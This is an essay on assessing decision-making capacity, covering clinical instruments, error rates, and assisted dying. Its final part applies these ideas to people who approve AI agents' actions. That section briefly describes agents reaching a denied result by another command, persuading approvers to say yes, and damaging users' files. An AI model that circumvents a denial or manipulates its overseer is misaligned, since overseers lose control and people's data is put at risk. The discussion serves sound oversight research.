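A patient can dispute her assessor's values only if she can see how they affected the verdict. A standard interview helps because every assessor must cover the same topics and score the answers by the same rules. The MacCAT-T is such an interview for the four abilities. Appelbaum wanted anyone who proposed an emotional requirement to show first that it was feasible and useful. Some instruments already assess more than the four abilities, though most add only a little.

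### What the instruments cover

In *Assessment of decisional capacity*, Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment, to see whether any would suit requests for assisted suicide. In assisted suicide, a person asks for help to end her life and carries out the last step herself. Only six instruments cover all four abilities and apply to the decision the patient actually faces, and the researchers could not obtain one of the six. The table shows what the other five add.

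| Instrument | Intended use | What it adds to the four abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Capacity to Consent to Treatment (ACCT) | Many treatment decisions | Questions about values and social circumstances, with visual aids |
| Bedside Capacity Assessment Tool (BCAT) | Many clinical situations, but not the more complex cases | A check that the patient's reasons fit her values |
| Competency Interview Schedule (CIS) | Psychiatric patients whose doctors recommend electroconvulsive therapy | Questions on other matters, such as whether she feels pressured or coerced |
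| MacCAT-T | Many treatment decisions | Nothing |
| U-Doc (from *Urteilsfähigkeit*, German for capacity) | Many decisions, under Swiss law | Values, life history, emotions, and pressure from within or from other people |

The BCAT's check requires little judgement about which values are good. If Mr Adler refuses bowel surgery because he could not bear a stoma, the assessor has to find out whether bodily privacy has mattered to him before, but does not have to decide whether it should. But Terence would also pass, because refusing food fits the value he places on thinness. An item that he would fail would have to test whether he ought to hold that value or whether it is really his, and both are much harder to score.

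Kupsch and colleagues concluded that none of the five tests suits requests for assisted suicide without changes. All of them are written for patients choosing between treatments, and most are also written for patients who are ill. In some countries, an old person who is not ill but no longer wants to live may ask for help to die. She has no diagnosis, so an examiner cannot score her on whether she accepts it.

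### What agreement can and cannot show

Most of the 23 instruments come with some figures on agreement between assessors, but often with little other evidence of reliability. Showing that an instrument gives the right answer is harder still, because nobody can independently establish who has capacity. Researchers have usually compared an instrument's results with experts' opinions or with an established test such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory, orientation and similar skills. Kupsch and colleagues note that this examination is not suitable for assessing capacity. It would be especially unhelpful for checking an item about values, since Terence could get full marks on it.

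Even the case for using a formal tool is weaker than one might expect. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, an American guide for family doctors, recommends the Aid to Capacity Evaluation to improve accuracy, but the recommendation has the lowest of three evidence grades, which covers expert opinion and usual practice.

When two assessors disagree about whether a patient has capacity, one of them must be wrong. Suppose they each examine the same 100 patients and reach different verdicts on 20. They have made at least 20 mistakes in 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 10%. The rate could be higher, because they may both be wrong about patients on whom they agree. In the Dutch study of severe anorexia, the psychiatrists' verdicts differed from the MacCAT-T results for roughly 25 of 70 women, so the average error rate of the two methods was at least about 18%,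 whichever was better.

To measure emotion fairly, assessors would first have to agree on what to look for. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, liaison psychiatrists, who see patients in general hospitals, described the difficulty of deciding how emotional is too emotional. Some considered how overwhelming the emotion was, and others considered whether it had led the patient to a decision that didn't fit her usual preferences. These approaches can lead to opposite verdicts. A woman so frightened that she can hardly speak may be refusing what she has always refused, while another may calmly give up everything she used to care about.

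### The arithmetic of a fifth criterion

An added criterion can do more harm than good even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clinicians assess 1,000 patients, of whom 200 lack capacity. The current test correctly identifies 140 of the 200 and misses 60. It also wrongly classifies 40 capable patients as incapable, while the other 760 pass.

The clinicians then add a criterion about emotion or values. It catches half of the 60 patients who lack capacity but passed the current test, or 30 people. It also wrongly fails 10% of the 760 capable patients who had passed, so 76 people lose the right to decide for themselves. If it wrongly failed only 2%, about 15 capable people would lose that right.

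| | Current test | With a fifth criterion, 10% error | With a fifth criterion, 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable patients found | 140 | 170 | 170 |
| Incapable patients missed | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Capable patients wrongly found incapable | 40 | 116 | about 55 |
| Capable patients among all those found incapable | 22% | 41% | about 25% |

With an error rate of 10%, more than 70% of the new findings of incapacity are wrong. The current test has already screened out most of the people who lack capacity, so only 60 of the 820 who pass, about 7%, lack it. The rest are capable, and even a low error rate among so many people produces a lot of mistakes.

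In this example, when the error rate is about 4%, the criterion takes the decision from as many capable people as incapable ones. Anyone who thinks, as Hawkins does, that taking the decision from a capable person is as bad as leaving it with an incapable one should want a lower error rate. To achieve that, two assessors would have to agree about at least 92% of the capable patients, which is a demanding standard for a judgement about whether a value is really someone's own.

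Clinicians could also get better results by using the criterion on fewer people. Suppose they apply it only to 100 of the 820, chosen because they have a separate reason to doubt these people's capacity, and that 40 of the 100 lack capacity. With the same 10% error rate, they would find 20 of the 40 and wrongly fail only 6 of the other 60. Hawkins narrows the group in this way by requiring that the person have a condition known to cause serious mistakes.

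This works only if the reason for doubting capacity is more than dislike of the patient's choice. *Capacity in vacuo* (Spencer, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) examined 72 capacity assessments by a hospital psychiatry service in England. The odds of a finding of incapacity were about 22 times as high when the patient did not agree to the proposed intervention, and about 24 times as high when the consequences of the decision were severe. These figures do not prove bias, because the audit was too small to estimate them precisely and confusion can itself make a patient refuse treatment. But the records would not have helped anyone check for bias, because only two of the 72 met the auditors' standard for documentation.

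### What Swiss doctors report

Many doctors already consider emotion and values, but they have no common method for doing so. For *Medical decision-making capacity* (2014), Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 3,500 doctors in Switzerland and analysed 763 replies. The doctors rated the four abilities as the most important criteria, but 69% also considered the patient's emotional involvement in the decision rather or very relevant, and 89% gave that rating to whether the patient reasoned from her own values.

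Few of the doctors had a tool for assessing any of this. Almost three quarters had never heard of the MacCAT-T, and only 2.5% used an instrument designed for capacity. Of those who assessed capacity explicitly, 93% relied on unstructured interviews using their own questions. About 60% never or rarely told patients that they were assessing their capacity, and patients who weren't told could not object to the method.

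The doctors' own values also played a part. About a quarter thought these were rather or very important in their evaluations. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making*, citing a further analysis by the same group, reports that another half said their values had rather little influence on how they judged capacity, and 22% said they had none. That last group may be the most worrying, since doctors who think they have no bias are unlikely to look for it. In the further analysis, doctors who cared more about achievement, power and their public image were more likely to demand more of a patient when the risks were higher.

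One question in the 2014 survey showed how a doctor's values can become a criterion for capacity. It described a man with cancer who turned down chemotherapy and asked for assisted suicide. Most of the doctors (58%) would have required the same mental abilities for assisted suicide as for refusing chemotherapy, and 36% would have required more. But 16% would not have found him capable unless they believed that suicide was his best choice. Hermann and colleagues call this unduly paternalistic. A doctor may refuse to take part in a suicide, but that objection is not evidence about the patient's mind.

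Of the Swiss doctors who replied, 43% said they would usually or always question a patient's capacity because she disagreed with their recommendation, but 64% would do so if she was desperate and accepted every treatment at once. These are answers to a questionnaire, so the English audit is a better guide to what happens on a ward. Only 22% of the Swiss doctors replied, and those with a special interest in capacity may have been more likely to reply.

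### An evaluation instead of a score

In their 2016 review, Hermann and colleagues argue against responding to these results with a stricter instrument that scores values. They think any general criterion for emotion or values would need an indefinite number of exceptions. A rule against strong emotion, for instance, would have to exempt a patient who has always decided emotionally, but perhaps not if the emotion has destroyed her concentration. A rule requiring stable values would have to allow for people who change their minds radically when they are dying.

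They also point out that the four abilities came from court cases, in which judges considered particular people in detail. They think researchers turned the results too directly into a standard measure that assessors now have to fit each new case into. They would rather have assessors interpret the patient's story, state which values and beliefs guided the verdict, and let others check and dispute it.

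The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences took a similar approach after the survey showed how uncertain doctors were, as its *Assessment of capacity in medical practice* explains. Its *Medical-ethical guidelines* (2019) keep four abilities, but one of them is "evaluative ability", the ability to give the decision a personal meaning in the light of the options. An assessor must not find a patient incapable merely because her decision is unexpected, though it may give him reason to look more closely. He must record the impairments behind a finding of incapacity and consider the arguments against it. The patient can ask for a second opinion, and an assessor whose values or interests make him substantially biased should leave the assessment to someone else.

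The Academy provides the U-Doc as the form for such an evaluation. Its designers meant it to guide assessors' judgement, so it has no strict definitions for measuring a patient's abilities. Of the five instruments in the table, only the U-Doc includes a reminder for assessors to examine their own values and conflicts of interest.

A psychiatrist using this approach might write that Donna understands the risk of infection, that she learned two days ago that her husband was leaving, and that she once recovered from a depression she had thought hopeless. He might add that he finds it hard to imagine wanting to live without legs. A MacCAT-T score sheet would show only that Donna had passed, but a colleague who read these notes could ask whether he had accepted her refusal too quickly because he sympathised with it.

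The U-Doc's developers gave 24 health professionals two hours of training, asked them to use the form for four months and then interviewed them. Users found that it helped them think through and justify a judgement, but the lack of fixed definitions could be unsettling. Poppe, Elger and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, went back to the interviews with the 18 physicians among them. One said that "it would be wonderful if there were any questionnaire with scores", like the ones for depression, but could not see how to make one.

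Two people using the U-Doc on the same patient might well reach different verdicts, and these interviews could not show whether they would. Two assessors with different values can declare those values honestly, record their reasons in full, and still disagree about Donna. Openness makes a bad verdict easier to challenge, but this helps the patient only if someone reads the reasons and has the power to change the result.

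Some value judgements may also remain in the guidelines' wording. For patients who refuse emergency treatment, the Academy asks whether they can give the situation "a personal and appropriate meaning". A frightened patient who cannot connect the decision with anything she cares about may fail to give it a personal meaning. But whether a meaning is *appropriate* depends on who is judging, and assessors should be careful with that word, given the guidelines' rule about unexpected decisions.

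Hermann and colleagues think empathy plays a crucial part in judging emotion, but most people find it easier to understand someone who resembles them. An assessor who relies on rapport could misjudge an autistic woman who discusses her cancer in a level voice, while one who takes the time to learn how she usually decides could judge her more fairly. A fixed questionnaire might also misjudge her, but she could point to the unfair item.

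Better assessments also help only if doctors act on them. Poppe and colleagues describe an old man with dementia and a gangrenous leg who refused amputation. A psychiatrist found that he lacked capacity, but the treating doctors respected his refusal anyway, and he died. *Compulsory Interventions in Severe and Persistent Mental Illness*, a survey of Swiss psychiatrists, found that some would have used coercion on a patient whom two independent experts had judged capable.

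### Assisted dying for mental illness

In assisted dying, a doctor administers a lethal drug to a patient or provides it for her to take herself. Several countries allow it for people who are not dying. A Swiss court has accepted a severe, untreatable psychological condition as a possible ground, according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* (Franke, Urwyler and Prüter-Schwarte, 2022). The patient must have decision-making capacity, but the illness that makes her want to die may also have impaired it.

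If assessors wrongly find her capable, someone who might have recovered will die, and nobody can correct the mistake. If they wrongly find her incapable, she must keep living with suffering that she is competent to judge unbearable. She can ask again, but the next assessor may treat her persistence as another symptom.

A finding of incapacity has different consequences here than when someone refuses treatment. If assessors find Terence incapable, his doctors may restrain him and feed him through a tube. When someone who wants a drug to end her life is found incapable, the drug is withheld, which intrudes less on her body. The case for an additional criterion is therefore stronger here than in ordinary medicine.

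No single error rate is fair for every decision. Suppose all 1,000 patients in the invented example had asked for help to die. With a 10% error rate, the fifth criterion would prevent 30 people without capacity from being helped to die and deny that help to 76 people with capacity. Someone who considered a wrongful death more than two and a half times as bad as a wrongful denial should accept the criterion. They could still reject it for treatment refusals, where each false finding of incapacity might lead to forced treatment.

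Doctors normally presume that an adult has capacity and assess it only if they have reason for doubt, but Kupsch and colleagues note that for assisted suicide, people often call for an assessment in every case. Assessing everyone can identify patients who lack capacity but would have raised no suspicion. It also exposes capable people whom no one doubted to the test's errors. A criterion that wrongly fails 10% of capable people would then fail 10% of all capable applicants, not just 10% of those whose capacity was in doubt.

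Spain's 2021 euthanasia law requires two doctors to assess the patient and a commission to approve the request before it is carried out. The law describes an incapable patient as lacking the understanding and will to govern herself autonomously, fully and effectively, but does not mention values in this definition. In *The role of the ethics expert in Spanish legislation on euthanasia*, Ramos-Pozón (2025) argues that the assessment should also establish that the patient's symptoms are not influencing her request and that the request is consistent with her values.

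Consistency with values could give troubling results if assessors applied it mechanically. A hypothetical woman of 45 has been depressed since she was 15 and has always said that life is not worth living, so her request to die fits everything she has said. Another woman, aged 60, loved her work and her garden until she developed bipolar disorder. After ten years and every available treatment, she has had enough, and her request to die conflicts with most of what she used to value. Assessors who looked only at consistency would pass the first woman, whose wish may be entirely a product of her depression, and count the conflict against the second, who may have thought about her decision very carefully.

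Ramos-Pozón wants assessors to apply it less simply, using narrative interviews in which patients explain their lives, beliefs and emotions. He also supports starting from the assumption that a patient's beliefs make sense. An assessor could then learn how the older woman came to her decision, and ask the younger one what, if anything, she has enjoyed and whether any treatment has ever changed how she saw her future. But the longer and less structured the interview, the more the verdict depends on the assessor.

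He proposes putting experts in medical ethics on the commissions, where they could ask doctors to explain why a request did or did not fit a patient's values. The commissions review cases before the death, while a mistake can still be corrected. Patients who are wrongly found incapable need an equally good chance of review. It is too early to say how well the system works for mental illness. The official figures that Ramos-Pozón cites cover 651 deaths under the Spanish law, most commonly of people with cancer or neurological disease.

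Even a capable person whose request fits their values may not qualify for help to die. Franke and colleagues describe a Belgian man, a serial violent and sexual offender serving a life sentence, who asked for an assisted death several times over three years. The authorities granted his request in 2014. A few months later they withdrew permission, mainly because the responsible doctor said he was suffering from imprisonment and not from an illness, so they did not need to find him incapable.

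Eligibility rules can thus screen out some of the patients whom critics want a test of values to exclude. In the Netherlands, doctor and patient must both conclude that there is no other reasonable solution. Under such a rule, a doctor could turn down someone in Donna's state because she would probably recover, without deciding whether her despair was really hers. But the rule can also harm a capable woman who is turned down after 20 years of treatment because her doctor still considers one more drug reasonable and she does not.

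## Which definition of capacity suits people who authorize AI actions

A patient who refuses treatment or asks for help to die is deciding about her own life, whereas people who authorize the actions of AI agents often make decisions that affect someone else's. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing files, and many agents ask a person for permission before certain steps. That person, the approver, can be unfit to decide in some of the ways a patient can. She may not understand the request, or she may be too tired or frightened to use what she understands.

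Charland, Kim and Hawkins all wrote their definitions of capacity for patients, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry limits the concept to medical decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed account of what makes a person good at supervising an AI system, but it draws on theories of moral responsibility. None of these works addresses whether an approver has capacity in the medical sense. Applying the medical definitions to approvers is therefore an argument by analogy, which fails wherever the reasons behind a definition apply only to patients.

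### What changes when other people bear the consequences

Value neutrality protects a patient's right to make foolish choices because the life at stake is her own, but an approver has no similar right over other people's money or medical records. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrules it when it ranks people of colour highly. He may reason well from values he has held all his life. The university should still remove him, and doing so would mean judging the content of his values.

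Inclusivity also matters much less for approvers than for patients. A test for patients has to let most adults pass, because nearly everyone faces medical decisions, but a hospital can decide that only five people may authorize changes to its records. An approver who is wrongly found unfit also loses less, because she can hand her shift to a colleague, whereas a patient might face forced treatment. An employer with enough other people to do the work might therefore accept a test like the invented fifth criterion, which excluded more people wrongly than rightly.

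Such a test can still harm approvers, because those who lose the role may lose income or a career. An employer who used a psychiatric diagnosis as a shortcut would also exclude people who do the job well. Diagnostic neutrality therefore applies to approvers almost unchanged.

Some approvers decide mainly for themselves, and the medical rules apply more fully to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) concerns people without professional software backgrounds who set limits on an agent's everyday actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things. A woman who lets an agent spend her own savings on a boat may be as unwise as a patient who refuses a good operation, but others have about as little right to stop her as they have to overrule the patient.

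Approvers also make more decisions than patients do. The MacCAT-T takes at least 15 minutes, so assessing an approver before each of 50 requests would take more than 12 hours. Her employer has to choose her in advance and then rely on quick checks while she works, such as how long she has been awake and how many requests she has answered. Clinicians judge capacity for one decision at one time, which is practical for an approver only when a request is unusually important.

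### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. In their account, a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to what the system does or to its effects. A broken stop button gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
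- *Self-control*: she can decide on any course open to her and follow through with it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks and gives suitable weight to the interests of everyone involved.

The first three conditions together make her morally responsible for what happens. This comes close to Carl Elliott's view that patients have capacity only if others can hold them accountable for their choices. But a morally responsible person can still do a job badly on purpose, so Sterz and colleagues add the fourth condition.

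They leave competence off the list because it mostly helps a person meet the other conditions. They also don't say how much of each condition is enough, since that depends on the system and its risks. An employer can therefore use their account to decide what to look for, but not how much of it to require.

Epistemic access largely corresponds to understanding, appreciation and reasoning in the four-abilities model. Causal power has no counterpart there, because the law gives effect to a capable patient's refusal. An approver's refusal may have less effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. If an engineer refuses one command and the agent gets the same result with another, her decision hasn't changed the outcome, even if her judgement was sound.

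Having no real choice may also change how people see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than others and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash. This does not show that they supervised the drone worse. But people who think their answer makes no difference have little reason to check a request carefully.

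Emotion matters to self-control because someone in a panic may be unable to do what she thinks best. Sterz and colleagues say that self-control can be lost through severe lack of sleep, drugs, seizures, or work too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. They do not require an overseer to feel anything in particular.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the organisations that make and use "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the circumstances call for it, overseers must be able to:

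- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems (deployers) to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.

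The Act is closer to the four-abilities model than to any of the proposals to extend it. Sterz and colleagues, who examined a nearly final version, match its requirements to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but find little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also think it odd that the Act singles out automation bias when exhaustion, lack of motivation and many other biases can do as much damage. A deployer could assign oversight to an engineer with the right training and authority at the end of a 20-hour shift. The Act's list does not cover her tiredness, although a court might decide that oversight in that state was not effective.

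### Emotional screening for nuclear duties

The United States armed forces already screen people for emotional stability before trusting them with decisions that could harm many others. Under the Department of Defense's 2015 manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, an official, usually a commander, must certify that each person who works with nuclear weapons is reliable. Medical staff report anything about the person's health that might affect her reliability, and supervisors and colleagues keep watching for changes. A commander can take someone off nuclear duties temporarily, for instance while she takes a medicine that makes her drowsy.

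Temporary removal would suit approvers well, because it depends on a person's present condition, not on her general fitness to run her own life. The emotional standard is harder to defend. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that it is hard to test whether the people commanders reject would have caused more of them. Screening may also discourage people who fear losing their duties from seeking treatment for depression, which would make the people the programme most needs to find harder to identify.

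The armed forces supplement screening with the two-person rule, under which nobody, however stable and reliable, may be alone with a nuclear weapon. An employer could likewise require a second approver for the most dangerous actions, in case the first approver's judgment is temporarily impaired. This helps only if the second approver judges the request independently, rather than approving it because the first one did.

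### How people answer permission requests

Users of Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

The company's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study, but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more other requests.

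Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The testers worked in a mock environment on code that was not theirs, so they may have taken less care than with their own. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual. Even if people caught such commands three times as often in real work, they would still miss more than half of them.

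People seem to look harder at some other requests. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. A plan is easier to object to, because users can dislike it without finding it dangerous. But it also gives them something to judge, because it describes in ordinary language what they will get.

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time. They clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. An employer who takes a long record of approvals as proof of an engineer's good judgement might be rewarding her for approving requests without reading them.

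People who approve fewer actions one by one can also be paying closer attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users checked fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. This could be a sensible way to divide attention, provided the agent does nothing irreversible before the user notices a problem.

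*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled users' files. In 105 of them, the user's review of the agent's requests was part of the problem. In 80, requests were approved automatically. This can happen when users switch to "YOLO mode", which approves everything, to avoid facing hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request left out information the user needed. A few reports had both problems. The reports show why some reviews fail, but not how often reviews prevent harm, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

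Some of this behaviour is reasonable for the person doing it. Sterz and colleagues note that if a system is nearly always right, it makes sense to turn one's attention to other work. When nothing bad happens for a while, people can develop what psychologists have called "learned carelessness". A test of general mental ability would not detect it, since intelligent people learn from experience too.

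An agent might also talk an approver into saying yes. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating to a cause differs from approving a command, and a tired engineer may not read the agent's arguments at all. The result is still worrying because the agent requesting permission often writes the explanation the approver relies on. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the researchers worded each request to describe the action without recommending approval.

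### An engineer at three in the morning

An invented case can test the definitions against one another. Ines is on call for a hospital's computer systems. At 3 a.m., an AI agent that repairs faults reports that an update has left 4,000 patients with two records each, and asks her permission to run a script to merge each pair. Nurses start giving out medicines at 6 a.m., and they may miss a prescription if they see only half of a patient's record. They could work from last night's printouts instead, but that would be slower, and the printouts wouldn't include any later changes.

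The script treats two records as the same person's if the name and date of birth match. If two patients share both, it will combine their records, and a nurse may give one of them a drug that only the other can safely take. Ines could make a backup first, which would take an hour. The request shows her only the command that starts the script and the agent's assurance that the merge is safe. She has been awake for 20 hours and answered 60 requests tonight.

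#### The four abilities

To show understanding, Ines would have to say what the script does, how it decides that two records belong together, and whether anyone could undo the merge. To show appreciation, she would have to accept that the danger is real for this request, including that the script will run on the hospital's live records and not on a test copy. To show reasoning, she would have to compare approving now with making a backup first, and with refusing and using the printouts instead. She would then have to give a clear answer.

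This standard suits approvers surprisingly well. In a few minutes on the telephone, a supervisor could check whether Ines meets it, without asking about her feelings or beliefs. Unlike a patient in a MacCAT-T interview, Ines has not heard the facts from anyone, so if she cannot explain how the script matches records, the fault lies with the request rather than with her, and the hospital would know to repair it.

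The main weakness is that she might pass the assessment and still approve requests carelessly. She could explain every danger of merging records at noon, when rested, but may fail to use that knowledge at three in the morning, as some people with frontal brain injuries do. The supervisor's call would partly make up for this by forcing her to think, but he cannot call about every request.

The four abilities also leave out what Ines wants. Suppose she understands exactly what a wrong match could do, does not much care, and approves because she wants to go back to bed. Her choice follows from her aims, so her reasoning is sound. In medicine, it is right to assess capacity without judging a patient's aims, but here Ines's aims are a reason to give the job to someone else.

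#### An added emotional ability

Charland would say that the facts must mean something to Ines, and the evidence about permission requests gives this some support. The sixty-first request she reviews looks like the previous 60, and she may no longer feel any alarm. If Damasio is right that bodily reactions learned from past losses steer people away from bad options, an approver who has suffered no losses may have no such reaction to warn her. This would help explain why testers in Anthropic's experiment noticed fewer dangerous commands later in a session, though fatigue or boredom explains it just as well.

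But if Ines has become numb to requests, she still has the ability to feel. She would pass a test of that ability, and she could become alert again after a night's sleep, or if the hospital sent her five requests a shift instead of 60.

A requirement of emotional stability would be more relevant, but a supervisor would have to decide what counts as stable. Fear that patients will miss their medicines could push Ines to approve too quickly. Fear of blame could lead her to refuse everything or to approve everything. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can lead people to approve everything when they have to file a report each time they overrule a system. An engineer who shows no fear may be calm or indifferent, or may feel fear without showing it. A hospital that judged engineers by their manner could turn away some autistic people who would do the job well.

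A supervisor can test for the harmful effects of emotion without measuring the emotion. He could show Ines two pairs of records that belong to different patients and see whether she becomes less confident that the merge is safe. This is Halpern's test of whether a belief responds to evidence, and a frightened engineer who stops to look at the records would pass it. He could also ask her to wait two minutes before answering. If she is too agitated to do that, she lacks the kind of self-control that matters for the decision.

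#### Authenticity

Authenticity seems a strange requirement for an engineer at work. Ines may follow the hospital's safety rules only because it pays her, and think most of them are silly, but her decisions would still protect patients. Another engineer might sincerely believe that hospitals should not keep electronic records, and approve a risky merge hoping to discredit those records. This second engineer should not be on call, even though her choice would be authentic.

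The best argument for authenticity is that an agent can persuade someone to approve an action despite their doubts. If Ines had doubts about the merge and approved it only because the agent's explanation was confident and well written, she did not add much to the decision. The hospital wanted a second judgement from her, but her approval reflected the agent's judgement.

But people often act well on advice, and changing your mind after hearing a good explanation is part of thinking. Hospital staff need to know whether Ines could have found a mistake in the explanation, which depends on her independence and the information she has. They do not need a theory of her true self. Sterz and colleagues describe ways to protect independent thinking, such as showing people the system's output only after they have formed their own view. Ines could look at ten pairs of records and decide how many belong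 together before she sees the agent's recommendation. This would probably take a few minutes, so it makes sense for the merge but not for all 60 requests.

#### Hawkins's test with other people's interests

Taken literally, Hawkins's definition depends on whether Ines can keep track of her own interests, which hardly matter here. The natural change is to test whether she can keep track of the interests of the patients whose records she may alter. Hawkins's comparison with most people also has to change, because most people could not judge a records script at all. The hospital should instead compare Ines with a qualified engineer who is rested and has time to review the script.

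Under Hawkins's two requirements, Ines would then be unfit to approve the merge if there were good evidence that she was about to make a mistake with serious consequences for the patients, and she was in a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Going 20 hours without sleep or having answered 60 requests could be such a condition. Researchers could measure the effects of both, which they have found hard to do for many psychiatric conditions. The definition also draws attention to the reason for asking Ines, which is to protect the patients.

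For an approver, however, either requirement is enough on its own. Hawkins needs both to protect a competent patient's freedom to make mistakes about her own life, but Ines has no such freedom with other people's records. Her supervisor should stop the merge if he has good evidence that it will harm patients, even if she is rested and attentive. He should also relieve her if she is in a state in which people miss most dangerous commands, before anyone knows whether tonight's request is dangerous.

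The revised definition also needs a requirement that Hawkins's didn't, an intention to serve the interests being tracked. Most people want their own lives to go well, so someone who can keep track of her own interests usually has a motive to serve them. Ines, however, may see exactly what is good for 4,000 patients she doesn't know and not care. Hawkins lets a grandmother sacrifice her own interests for her family, but Ines must not sacrifice the patients' interests for an hour's sleep. This is why Sterz and colleagues list fitting intentions separately.

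Patients' interests can also conflict. If the merge would help 3,998 people and endanger two, Ines cannot ask each of them what makes life worth living, as Hawkins would have an assessor ask one patient. She needs a rule from the hospital about which risks to accept. With such a rule, the hospital makes most of the value judgements beforehand, and she has to understand the rule well enough to notice when a request breaks it.

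The table shows what each definition would imply if Ines approved the merge in each of four states. The two additions apply on top of the four abilities.

| Ines's state | Four abilities | With emotional ability | With authenticity | Tracking patients' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell what the script does | Unfit | Unfit | Unfit | Unfit |
| Understands but approves out of habit after 60 requests | Fit, if someone assessed her earlier in the day | Probably fit | Unclear | Unfit |
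| Understands but relies on the agent's assurance despite her own doubts | Probably fit | Probably fit | Perhaps unfit | Unfit, if such reliance is known to cause mistakes |
| Understands but does not care about the patients | Fit | Perhaps unfit | Fit, if the indifference is her own | Fit, unless the job also requires good intentions |

Tracking patients' interests works best in the two middle cases, which resemble what researchers have observed most often. In the last case it must be supplemented by a requirement of good intentions, which an employer would have trouble checking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests or bad intentions from doing the job badly, although more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. An employer can also remove obvious temptations. A hospital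 bonus for closing faults quickly, for example, would give Ines a reason to approve the merge that has nothing to do with the patients.

### Whether higher stakes call for more ability

A wrong answer about the merge could kill someone, while a wrong answer to most of the other 60 requests could at worst waste a few minutes. In *Re T*, an English case about a patient's capacity, the court held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argue for or against this idea. Twenty-two, including earlier work by Kim, support it. Twelve argue for keeping the required level of ability the same but requiring stronger evidence that the patient has reached it when more is at stake. The other seven support neither view.

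Supporters mostly say that a variable threshold fits what clinicians and courts already do, and that it balances a patient's freedom against her welfare. Opponents fear doctors will raise the threshold whenever they dislike a decision. If doctors can declare a patient incompetent because her choice is risky enough, the rule that they must respect competent choices protects her very little.

One psychiatrist interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described a woman with anorexia who also had trouble swallowing. An assessor had found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than her doctors had thought, and the psychiatrist found her capable. The lower risk may not fully explain the change, since a different person made the second assessment, but if it does, the woman gained capacity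 because of a fact about food.

That result is a problem for anyone who thinks of capacity as something inside a person. Berens and Kim found that all nine publications that clearly take this view reject a variable threshold, while 16 of the 17 that let outside circumstances count accept one. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "capacity". Some writers would avoid that dispute by asking first whether the person has the ability to decide, and then whether others should honour the decision.

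Employers already separate ability from authority in this way. A junior engineer may be able to merge records and still need a senior colleague's signature, and nobody thinks this insults her intelligence. Eleven of the publications make a charge of paternalism, but it has little force here because the employer restricts her to protect the patients, not for her own good. The case for a variable threshold is therefore stronger for approvers than for patients.

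Simple arithmetic also supports it. Let *p* be the chance that the merge is faulty, *H* the harm a faulty merge would do, and *D* the harm of holding back a sound one. Approving does less harm on average when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*, that is, when *p* is below *D* / (*D* + *H*). If a faulty merge would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, Ines should approve only if the chance of a fault is below 1%. If a backup reduced the harm to four times that of a delay, she could accept a chance of up to 20%.

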